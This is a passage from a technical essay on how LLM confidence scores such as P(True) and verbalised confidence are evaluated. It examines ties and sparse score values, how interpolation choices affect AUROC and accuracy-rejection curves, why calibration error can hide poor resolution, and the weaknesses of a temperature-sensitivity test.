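No answers score above the "True" group, so t and a are zero and the error rate is b/g, or 150/780 = 19.2%, for any j. The expected accuracy therefore stays at 80.8% whether the user discards half of the "True" answers or nearly all of them.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, measured the harm caused by sparse scores on real data. They studied verbalised confidence, a figure such as 90% that the model writes as text. One of their tests used SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences that a model must label positive or negative. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave only eight distinct confidence values across the set: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

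At one threshold, the system rejected 23.6% of the sentences and got 97.9% of the rest right. The next threshold rejected 39.7% and gave an accuracy of 98.7%. These figures imply about 14 errors among the 667 sentences kept at the first threshold, so rejecting one more error would have raised accuracy above 98%. Instead, the system had to reject another 140 sentences, only about seven of which were errors. A finer version of the score, which weights the digits by their token probabilities, passed 98% after rejecting 28.1% of the sentences.

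The size of this jump depends partly on the choice of target. A user who accepted 97.9% would have lost nothing, and with 872 sentences a single error can decide whether a threshold reaches 98%. But the large group of ties at 95% exists whatever the target, and similar groups are common. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no problems, which gave 25 usable combinations. Verbalised confidence had between 1 and 13 threshold levels, with a median of six. In the median case, 58% of the answers were tied at the most common level.

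The scores in that study often ranked answers well despite having so few distinct values. Sun and colleagues also tried breaking the ties by adding small random amounts to the scores. In 17 of the 18 combinations where they tried this, it did not let the system answer more questions at the same error limit.

### How the drawing of the curve changes which method wins

To compare methods with a single number, researchers compute the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which requires choosing how to interpolate between its points. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold.

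Whether the points are joined by straight lines or steps matters little with thousands of distinct scores, because the points are so close together, but it matters a great deal with only two. In the example of 1,000 answers, the area is 0.87 with straight lines and 0.78 with steps. Most of the difference comes from the stretch after the last real threshold, where the straight line climbs from 80.8% to 100% accuracy. This line implies that rejecting about 80% of the answers could give 95% accuracy, but no threshold does this, and random rejection leaves accuracy at 80.8%.

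Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on SST-2 and three other datasets, which cover finer grades of sentiment, the topics of questions on Yahoo Answers, and the relevance of Amazon products to a search. Besides plain verbalised confidence, they tested:

- top-2 verbalisation, where the model gives its two best guesses with a confidence for each
- consistency sampling, where the score is the share of four sampled answers that agree on the most common label
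- verbalisation sampling, which averages the confidence figures from four samples
- the token probability of the chosen label

The way of drawing the curve changed the rank of every method for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Area with straight lines | Rank | Area with steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Plain verbalised confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
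| Top-2 verbalisation | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Verbalisation sampling | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Consistency sampling fell from first with straight lines to last with steps. With four samples, it gives the top score to every question on which all four agree, and this group is probably very large. If so, the straight line from there to 100% accuracy adds a lot of area that no user could obtain. Token probability, which has many distinct values, scored the same either way. Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated the comparison on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without token probabilities because the service they used did not return them. Consistency sampling again came first with straight lines and last of the four methods with steps.

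The paper recommends stepwise interpolation, and the example supports that for this curve. Breaking the ties at random gives an average area of 0.795, much closer to the stepwise 0.784 than to the linear 0.871. The paper also says that LM-Polygraph, which breaks ties at random, approximates linear interpolation. In the example this is true up to the last real threshold. Beyond it, random ordering gives a flat line at 80.8%, while linear interpolation climbs to 100%.

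AUROC is the area under a different curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the share of incorrect answers that pass the threshold. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite Muschelli when they describe steps as the default for this curve, but Muschelli found that most software joins the points with straight lines. Those lines give ties exactly half credit, which is the right average for random ordering. Muschelli objects that they also make a binary score look as if it had intermediate thresholds.

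Some programs avoid interpolation by sorting the answers and leaving ties in the order of the data file. This can be worse, because if the file happens to list the correct answers first, the score will look excellent. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) evaluated a confidence score that took four distinct values and had a tie fraction above 0.91. The study broke the ties at random 200 times and averaged the results so that file order would not affect them.

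### More values do not guarantee a better ranking

It would be easy to conclude that a score with more values is a better score. The same experiment by Merdjanovska and colleagues is good evidence against this. They measured how concentrated each score was by the share of answers that had one of its five most common values:

| Method | Share of answers in the five most common values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
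| Consistency sampling | 100% | 0.573 |
| Top-2 verbalisation | 93% | 0.689 |
| Plain verbalised confidence | 92% | 0.661 |
| Verbalisation sampling | 45% | 0.678 |
| Token probability | 0% | 0.623 |

The token probability had almost no ties, yet its AUROC was lower than that of plain verbalised confidence, which put 92% of answers on five values. The method with the best AUROC put 93% on five values. With Qwen's reasoning mode switched on, the token probability did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.529 against 0.659 for plain verbalised confidence. A continuous score can still rank answers poorly, and then the extra thresholds it allows don't help the user.

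However, the token probability scored slightly higher than plain verbalised confidence on the stepwise area, at 0.723 against 0.713. That measure favours scores with more thresholds. The better method therefore depends on whether the user needs a good overall ranking of answers or fine control over how many to reject.

Merdjanovska and colleagues mention P(True) but did not test it. They counted distinct values among figures that a model writes out, and models write certain round numbers more often than others. The probability reading of P(True) does not involve writing a number, so there is no reason to expect it to cluster at 95%. But ties affect AUROC, thresholds and curves in the same way for any score. The hard reading has two values, fewer than the eight from Qwen3-32B, and a sampled reading with four verdicts has only five. Drawing straight lines between so few points on a curve could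 inflate the results for both readings in the same way.

Sun and colleagues calculated confidence scores from the probabilities that Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer to a classification question. Between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99. After rounding to four decimal places, 24 to 91 distinct levels remained, compared with a median of six for verbalised confidence. The models were answering the question itself, not judging a proposed answer, but the results suggest that even probabilities crowded near 1 offer many more thresholds than written confidence figures.

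### Why calibration error can miss the problem

The constant score of Matta and colleagues had a calibration error of zero, and a two-valued score can reach zero as well. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose that the hard reading gives "True" answers a score of 1 and "False" answers a score of 0. The "True" group is right 80.8% of the time and the "False" group 31.8%, so

calibration error = 0.78 × |1 − 0.808| + 0.22 × |0 − 0.318| = 0.22

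Replacing the 1 with 0.808 and the 0 with 0.318 reduces this error to zero. But half of the pairs still tie and AUROC is still 0.70, so the editor can't rank the answers any better than before.

A nearly constant score can appear well calibrated by luck. Suppose every P(True) is between 0.95 and 1, with an average of 0.98, and the model is right 97% of the time. With twenty bins of equal width, all the answers fall into the top bin and the calibration error is 0.01, whether the incorrect answers have the lowest scores or the highest. If the same scores appeared on harder questions, where the model was right half the time, the error would be 0.48. When all the scores share one bin, calibration error measures only the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so a low value may just mean that the questions were easy.

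Müller's team gives this warning about polarised models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, and so plots the distribution of scores next to the calibration error. Bins with equal numbers of answers, like those of Kadavath and colleagues, can also help because they divide a crowded range more finely, but they can't separate answers with identical scores.

A better check is to split the error into parts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Apart from small effects of binning, it breaks down as

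Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared form of calibration error, so lower is better. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each bin is from the overall accuracy, so higher is better:

resolution = Σ (share of answers in bin) × (accuracy in bin − overall accuracy)²

A constant score has zero resolution, a component of the Brier score, even if it is well calibrated. For the 1,000 answers, the two verdicts give a resolution of 0.78 × (0.808 − 0.70)² + 0.22 × (0.318 − 0.70)² = 0.041, compared with 0.21 for a perfect score.

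*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applies this breakdown to 842 questions. It compares three signals from small Qwen2.5 models, which answered 28% of the questions correctly. The first is a verbal signal, for which the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The second is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The third is the agreement among ten sampled answers.

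| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst resolution, so choosing a method by calibration error alone would have selected the one that was worst at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. After recalibration, the verbal confidence values stayed close to the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task they never went above 0.50. Agreement among samples had almost twice the calibration error, but it also had twice the resolution and the best Brier score.

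Sampling agreement is also a coarse score, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason for its higher calibration error. Coarseness may therefore raise calibration error in one method while another coarse method looks well calibrated, so neither a high nor a low calibration error reliably shows whether a score is coarse.

Training a model for better calibration can run into the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and a penalty equal to the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not improve, and the model still used only a few distinct confidence values for each question. It had mostly shifted between these values until their average was about right.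 After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

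## What happens to the score when the sampling temperature changes

Song and colleagues criticize P(True) based on a test that, unlike AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score, does not require knowing which answers are correct. They ask a model the same questions at several sampling temperatures and check whether a method's uncertainty score rises every time the temperature does.

### The TSU test and its results

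They call the measure Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty, or TSU. Write U(T) for the uncertainty score of a question at temperature T. For temperatures T₁ < T₂ < … < Tₙ,

TSU(T₁, …, Tₙ) = share of questions for which U(T₁) < U(T₂) < … < U(Tₙ)

The inequalities are strict, so a question counts as a failure if its score stays the same at any step. The reasoning is that a higher temperature makes the answers more random, so a good uncertainty score should rise, and a fine-grained one should rise at every step.

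The experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (general knowledge), SciQ (science), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). For each question set, the paper reports TSU for all six pairs of temperatures, for both groups of three neighbouring temperatures, and for all four together. The methods included P(True), verbalised confidence, Inv-Entropy, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely several sampled answers differ in meaning.

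In the table, the first figure in each cell is TSU from 0.3 to 1.4, and the second is TSU over 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, both in per cent:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.98 / 0.00 | 1.33 / 0.00 | 2.04 / 0.00 | 5.02 / 0.00 | 3.98 / 0.00 |
| Verbalised confidence | 41.84 / 4.92 | 31.42 / 6.12 | 36.08 / 3.09 | 32.50 / 2.59 | 35.05 / 6.19 |
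| Semantic entropy | 25.51 / 5.35 | 27.62 / 4.31 | 39.80 / 10.20 | 42.08 / 4.93 | 77.55 / 13.27 |
| Inv-Entropy | 92.86 / 47.21 | 75.84 / 35.71 | 91.75 / 41.24 | 90.82 / 43.88 | 93.68 / 44.21 |

P(True) scored below 7% in 28 of the 30 tests with two temperatures. The two exceptions were both on GSM8K, where it scored 17.35% with temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and 11.22% with temperatures of 0.7 and 1.4. It scored 0.00 in all 15 tests with three or four temperatures.

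Song and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each set, but many of the shares are multiples of 1/98 (1.02%, 2.04%, 3.06%, 4.08%), so the TSU test may have covered only about a hundred questions. If so, 1.02% represents a single question. Inv-Entropy also uses 50 answers per question, five for each of ten wordings, while P(True) judges only one answer.

### Why a score with two values gets zero

On the hard reading, the uncertainty score is 0 when the verdict is "True" and 1 when it is "False". A strict rise over three temperatures, U(T₁) < U(T₂) < U(T₃), requires three different values. The score has only two, so no question can meet this condition and TSU is exactly zero. By the same argument, a score with V distinct values has a TSU of zero over any sequence of more than V temperatures.

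With two temperatures, a question passes only if its score goes from 0 ("True") at the lower temperature to 1 ("False") at the higher one. TSU is the share of questions that pass. Questions that keep the same verdict are ties and count as failures, as do those that go from "False" to "True".

None of this depends on what the model knows. Even if its verdicts are always right, so that AUROC is 1, TSU over three temperatures is zero. With such verdicts, TSU over two temperatures is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at the lower temperature and incorrectly at the higher one, so it is also zero if the model answers every question correctly at both.

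A hard reading would produce the zeros in Song and colleagues' results from any model, but the zeros don't prove that the score was a hard reading. Verbalised confidence has more than two values, and it also got 0.00 over all four temperatures on SciQ and MMLU. A score that seldom rises at one temperature step will rarely rise at two in a row. On GSM8K, P(True) rose for 17.35% of questions when the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.0, and for 6.12% when it went from 1.0 to 1.4. If the two steps were independent, P(True) would rise at both for about 1% of questions.

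### Which version of P(True) the figures come from

The paper doesn't give its prompt for P(True), and the published code adds only a little detail about how the score was computed. In Song and colleagues' instructions for the code, semantic entropy has its own script, while the other baselines run through lmpolygraph.py, which has options for the method and the temperature. But the LM-Polygraph library contains several versions of the score, and its *lm_polygraph.estimators package* lists separate modules for p_true, p_true_sampling and p_true_empirical.

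The standard version, p_true, needs token probabilities, which the LM-Polygraph library did not originally provide for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In its *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.model*, the class for closed models uses gpt-3.5-turbo as its example and raises an error if a method needs logits. A newer release, documented in *lm_polygraph.utils.model module*, can return log probabilities from OpenAI models, but only if the user turns on an option that is off by default.

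The most likely candidates are therefore a single verdict and the sampled reading. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* uses the sampled reading for closed models, and Song and colleagues cite that paper for their choice of baselines. Their word "binary" fits a single verdict better, since even two verdicts allow three values, but the published material is not enough to tell which one they used.

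The library's standard version would have done even worse on this test. In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.prompt*, the model judges its greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable token. Dividing all the logits by a temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, so the greedy answer is the same at 0.3 and at 1.4. The library also keeps the original token scores, not the ones altered by the generation settings, so temperature doesn't affect the verdict either. Every comparison ties, and TSU is zero for both two and four temperatures. The score here is a continuous log probability, and it fails only because its calculation doesn't depend on the temperature.

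Other software behaves differently. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for a widely used library for running language models, lists raw logits and "processed" prediction scores as separate outputs. Two researchers who take P(True) from different outputs could get different TSU results from the same model.

### The temperature of the answer and the temperature of the verdict

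Temperature can affect P(True) at two steps. A higher temperature may lead the model to write a different answer, and it may also change the probability the model gives to "True" when it then judges that answer. TSU varies a single temperature and doesn't specify which step it applies to.

Take the verdict first, and hold the answer fixed. With a logit margin of m, reading the verdict at temperature T gives

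P(True) = sigmoid(m / T)

1 − P(True) = sigmoid(−m / T)

As T increases, m / T moves closer to zero and both scores move closer to 0.5. If the margin is positive, 1 − P(True) starts below 0.5 and rises. If the margin is negative, it starts above 0.5 and falls:

| Temperature | 1 − P(True) for a margin of 2 | For a margin of −2 | For a margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000000000003 |
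| 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.946 | 0.00001 |
| 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4 | 0.193 | 0.807 | 0.003 |

The uncertainty score therefore rises with temperature exactly when the margin is positive, meaning the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False". This makes TSU the share of answers that the model labels "True", however many temperatures the test includes. In the earlier example, the model labeled 780 of the 1,000 answers "True", so TSU would be 78%, even though 150 of those 780 were wrong. A model that labeled all 1,000 answers "True" would get 100%, while one that labeled every answer correctly would get only 70%, because only 700 were right.

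This rule applies to the normalised score. The raw probability of "True" falls as the temperature rises when the logit for "True" is above the probability-weighted average logit of the whole vocabulary. This always happens when "True" is the most probable token, but at higher temperatures it can also happen for an answer the model judges false.

In Song and colleagues' experiment, P(True) doesn't behave like an exact probability read at temperature T. If it did, and the answers stayed the same, TSU would be the same in all nine tests on a given set of questions. On MMLU, TSU was about 5% for the pair of temperatures 0.3 and 1.4, but zero for every sequence of three temperatures.

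Rounding can bring the exact score down to zero as well. For a margin of 8, all four values in the table round to 0.00 at two decimal places, so the question fails. Sampling verdicts has a similar effect, because a confident model rarely says "False" even at a temperature of 1.4. For a fixed answer, the chance that the measured uncertainty rises between 0.3 and 1.4 is:

| Logit margin | One verdict at each temperature | Ten verdicts at each | Exact probability |
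|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 24% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 100% |

The low figures for P(True) over two temperatures could come from single verdicts with margins around 5, or from ten verdicts with margins around 8. A score based on ten verdicts has eleven possible values, so a TSU of 3% is not good evidence that a score has only two possible values.

Suppose that temperature affects only the answer, and that the verdict is an exact probability at a fixed temperature. The score can then change only if the answer changes. If the model writes "Paris" at both 0.3 and 1.4, P(True) is the same both times, and the question counts as a failure. For uncertainty to rise strictly over three temperatures, the model must give three different answers, each with a lower P(True) than the one before. A question that only ever gets two different answers can't pass, even though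 P(True) is continuous.

Such repeats were probably common in this experiment, since the prompts told the model to answer concisely and return only the name or the result. GSM8K may be a partial exception, because a model that has to state the result of a calculation without showing its working could give many different wrong numbers. This could be why P(True) had its two highest TSU figures on that dataset.

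### Uncertainty about an answer and about a question

Whether a score should rise with temperature depends on what it measures. P(True) is about one particular answer. The chance that Paris is the capital of France doesn't depend on the sampling temperature, so a good score for that answer should be the same at 0.3 and at 1.4. TSU counts an unchanged score as a failure, even though it is correct here.

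A score for how widely the model's possible answers vary is a different matter. Suppose the model chooses among several answers i with logits z(i), and the softmax at temperature T gives each a probability p(i). The entropy of this choice, H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), changes with temperature at the rate

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the probabilities. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the answers have the same logit. In every other case the entropy rises at every temperature. For two answers with logits of 2 and 0, it is 0.01 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.21 at 0.7, 0.37 at 1.0 and 0.49 at 1.4. This is a sound basis for Song and colleagues' premise, but only for scores of this kind.

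Even then, the rise is not certain once wordings with the same meaning count as one answer. Suppose the model can give answer A in a single wording with a logit of 3, or answer B in any of 20 wordings with a logit of 0 each. At a temperature of 0.3, A has almost all the probability. At 1.0 the two answers are nearly level, and at 1.4 B has 70%, because its 20 wordings together outweigh A. The entropy over the two meanings is 0.01, 0.52, 0.69 and 0.61 at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. Because it falls between 1.0 and 1.4, an exact measure of the spread in meaning would fail the test on this question.

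Averaging 1 − P(True) over many sampled answers gives an uncertainty score for the question. If the verdicts themselves don't depend on temperature, this average rises with temperature exactly when P(True) and the logits of the answers are positively correlated, meaning that the model tends to judge its more probable answers truer. Testing whether the average rises would therefore provide information about the verdicts. Sampling only one answer at each temperature hides most of the effect, because both samples are often the same answer and so get the same score. For example, suppose the model gives a correct answer 95% of the time at 0.7 and 81% of the time at 1.4, and has a P(True) of 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.2 for the only alternative. The average uncertainty rises from 0.14 to 0.23, but with one answer per temperature, the score rises for only about 18% of such questions and stays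 the same for 78%.

### What TSU is good for

One large practical advantage of TSU, noted in the slides by Song and colleagues, is that it doesn't need correctness labels. AUROC does, so it isn't available for the many uses of language models, such as open-ended writing, that have no agreed correct answer. Where AUROC is available, it is only as reliable as the labels. On four of the five question sets, Song and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge whether each answer matched the reference. TSU could also be a reasonable check for someone who wants a score to track how unpredictable a system's output is, whether or not the output is right.

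As evidence of granularity, however, TSU has a serious weakness, because a score can do well on it without containing any information. Suppose that a score is a fresh random draw at each temperature from V equally likely values. The chance of a strict rise over n temperatures is

[V! / (n! (V − n)!)] / Vⁿ

since each set of n different values has exactly one rising order. This gives:

| Possible values | Two temperatures | Three temperatures | Four temperatures |
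|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 11 | 45% | 12.4% | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 16.7% | 4.2% |

Continuous random numbers would have beaten P(True) in all 45 tests. In the table of results above, they would also have beaten verbalised confidence on every dataset, and semantic entropy everywhere except in the two-temperature test on GSM8K. Inv-Entropy is clearly better than random numbers, with 14% to 31% over four temperatures, so its score responds to temperature. But one method may beat another just because it has fewer ties.

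Song and colleagues consider their TSU results consistent with the AUROC results. This is true for Inv-Entropy, but not for P(True) and verbalised confidence. Verbalised confidence had by far the higher TSU on all five sets, but P(True) had the higher AUROC on three of them: SciQ (0.522 against 0.480), Natural Questions (0.559 against 0.549) and GSM8K (0.571 against 0.557). These differences are within the margin of error, but they are no evidence that the method with the much higher TSU was better at picking out wrong answers.

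A low TSU can also mean that a score falls as temperature rises. Kernel language entropy, another baseline built on the similarity of sampled answers, had a TSU of 1.28% on TriviaQA across temperatures from 0.3 to 1.4, almost as low as P(True). Its AUROC at 1.4 was 0.155, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ties pull AUROC towards 0.5, so the score must have ranked the answers largely backwards. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.845, above the 0.810 of Inv-Entropy at that temperature. Perhaps the experiment used a measure of confidence as a measure of uncertainty. Reporting rises, ties and falls separately would have distinguished a score that falls with temperature from one that doesn't change.

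### Temperature and discrimination

AUROC at each temperature is better evidence about whether P(True) is useful, because it depends on which answers were correct:

| Question set and method | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, P(True) | 0.604 | 0.592 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| TriviaQA, verbalised confidence | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.578 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.700 | 0.732 |
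| TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.827 | 0.810 |
| SciQ, P(True) | 0.566 | 0.522 | 0.531 | 0.545 |
| SciQ, verbalised confidence | 0.625 | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| SciQ, semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.773 |
| SciQ, Inv-Entropy | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.795 |

P(True) is only slightly better than guessing at every temperature. Its standard deviations are between 0.026 and 0.050, so the small changes between temperatures may be noise. Reading the verdict at a different temperature could not have changed the scores in this table for an exact P(True), because dividing every margin by the same number keeps the answers in the same order, so any real change would have to come from the answers themselves.

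In the paper's main comparison, the AUROC of P(True) across all five datasets ranged from 0.474 on MMLU to 0.604 on TriviaQA. The baseline figures in that comparison match the results at a temperature of 0.3 for TriviaQA and 0.7 for SciQ. The choice of temperature matters for semantic entropy, which did worse than P(True) on TriviaQA at 0.3 (0.579 against 0.604) but much better at 1.4 (0.732 against 0.583).

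Song and colleagues also tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUROC of P(True) was 0.578 on TriviaQA, 0.516 on SciQ, 0.458 on Natural Questions, 0.391 on MMLU and 0.321 on GSM8K. Ties can't explain the MMLU and GSM8K figures, because a score that tied every pair would have an AUROC of 0.5. On those two datasets, the model tended to give wrong answers a higher P(True) than right ones.

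Semantic entropy's steady improvement with temperature has a parallel in later work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. The confidence score was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Before collecting the data, Cacioli predicted that temperature would change the models' overall confidence but not how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones.

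Contrary to the prediction, AUROC rose with temperature in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.071 to 0.146. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct's AUROC went from 0.620 at the lowest temperature to 0.764 at the highest. Accuracy fell as temperature rose, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base version of Llama-3-8B. In a manual check, the automatic marking had missed about 30% of the correct answers, so the exact levels are doubtful, but the direction of change was the same throughout.

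Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread of log probabilities at higher temperatures, which separates correct from incorrect answers better. Temperature also changes the answers. At 2.0 a model writes some answers to which it assigns very low probability, and those are probably easier to recognise as wrong than the plausible mistakes it makes at 0.1. When Cacioli instead scored a fixed correct and a fixed incorrect answer to each question, nothing was sampled, so temperature could not change the answers. A higher AUROC at a higher temperature can therefore reflect mistakes that are easier to recognise, and a user who raised the temperature to increase the AUROC would also get more of those mistakes.

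## Whether P(True) is coarse or simply mistaken

A confidence score can rank answers badly because correct and incorrect answers tie, or because the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A finer score could fix only the ties. Song and colleagues' AUROC figures for P(True), most of them close to 0.5, could reflect either problem, because it is unclear how they obtained the score. Tests that use the model's probability for "True" are more useful for telling the two apart, since a continuous score produces few exact ties unless it is rounded.

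### Two faults that give the same AUROC

Take all the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Suppose that a share s of them tie and that the score orders the rest correctly. Each tie counts as half, so

AUROC = (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2

Now suppose that nothing ties, but a share f of the wrong answers come from firm false beliefs, and the model scores these exactly as it scores correct answers. A correct answer then beats one of these only half the time. If the score puts every other wrong answer below the correct ones,

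AUROC = (1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

An AUROC of 0.80 could therefore equally come from a score that ties 40% of the pairs or from a score with no ties, where the model assigns a high P(True) to 40% of its errors.

AUROC still limits the share of tied pairs to at most 2 × (1 − AUROC), so a score with an AUROC of 0.90 ties at most 20% of pairs. Ties alone can't bring AUROC below 0.5, so they can't fully explain the values below 0.5 in Song and colleagues' tests.

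### How well the continuous score ranks short answers

In early tests of P(True), Kadavath and colleagues used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. P(True) separated correct from incorrect answers better in larger models, and answers that scored above 0.5 were correct more often than answers overall.

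Results from 2026 are much more mixed. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked whether P(True) is worth its extra query, since a model's answer already comes with probabilities. The study compared P(True) with two scores based on the log probabilities of the tokens in each multiple-choice option. One score is their sum, and the other is their average, which keeps long options from being at a disadvantage. For each score, a softmax over the options gives the confidence in the top one. P(True) is measured for the option with the highest average.

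The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The table gives AUROC with the study's default prompt:

| Model | ARC: averaged | ARC: summed | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: averaged | TruthfulQA: summed | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
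| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) was neither very coarse nor badly mistaken. Its AUROC of 0.886 means that at most 23% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer can have tied. For TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, P(True) was badly mistaken, and finer scores would not have helped. Its AUROC of 0.363 means that the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scored higher was 27 percentage points larger than the share in which the right answer did.

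The 0.494 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is harder to interpret, because many tied scores or a random ordering would each produce it. This model normally reasons at length before it answers, but it could not do so in this test. It picked the right option on ARC-Challenge only 27.8% of the time, so its result is weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use.

The wording of the question mattered on TruthfulQA but hardly at all on ARC-Challenge. When Phalod reworded the prompt as a request to audit the answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, while no model's AUROC on ARC-Challenge changed by more than 0.026.

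P(True) can also have a respectable AUROC when many of the answers it scores highest are wrong. On ARC-Challenge, it let Qwen2.5-7B answer 46% of the questions with an error rate of 10%. On TruthfulQA, where its AUROC was 0.667, it let the model answer fewer than 1% of the questions even at an error rate of 20%. Summed likelihood, which chooses its own answers, let the model answer 35% at that error rate.

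P(True) may have been mistaken here, with the model most confident in popular misconceptions. It may instead have been too coarse, with right and wrong answers sharing a score rounded to 1. Such ties are possible because the study loaded its models in 16-bit half precision by default, and it did not correct for them.

Yeom and colleagues found more consistent results on short factual answers. Averaged over their ten open-weight models and every combination of languages, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.822 on TriviaQA, 0.799 on a new set of questions about particular countries and cultures, and 0.691 on a multilingual version of MMLU. Calibration was poor on all three, with average errors between 0.27 and 0.37. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and answered only 32% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. P(True) was thus useful for telling their wrong answers from their right ones,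 but its values should not be read as probabilities.

Flawed questions and scoring may account for some of the shortfall on MMLU. Human reviewers found major defects, such as fractions that had turned into dates, in 38 of 144 sampled questions, mostly translated ones. The study also marked an answer correct if it chose the right letter, even when the explanation was wrong. Responding "False" to such an answer may be reasonable, but the test counts it as a mistake.

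*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 16 uncertainty methods on answers that small models gave without writing out any reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, P(True) had the highest AUROC of the 16 (0.858) and a calibration error of 0.53. For Llama-3.2-1B, its AUROC was close to chance on TriviaQA (0.523) and on the math problems of GSM8K (0.481), and clearly below chance on the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval (0.357).

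The larger Llama-3.2-3B did no better on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.487. This is surprising, because Yeom and colleagues included the same model among the ten they tested. If it had scored 0.487 there too, the other nine would have needed an average of 0.859 to reach the overall 0.822. That is possible, but a different prompt or model version seems at least as likely. The AUROC of P(True) therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the questions, so a single score should not be treated as a fixed property of the method.

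### Long answers and answers based on a document

The evidence is worse for long answers. For the second experiment in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models with up to 120 billion parameters. The questions covered science and mathematics, and average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on graduate-level science. For multiple-choice questions, the model argued separately about whether each option was correct. P(True) was then computed for the whole response.

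The calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between P(True) and correctness. Müller and colleagues attribute this to polarisation, in which the token probabilities collapse towards 1 and the score is high whether or not the answer is right. If they are correct, this is the best argument that coarseness explains the lack of a relation.

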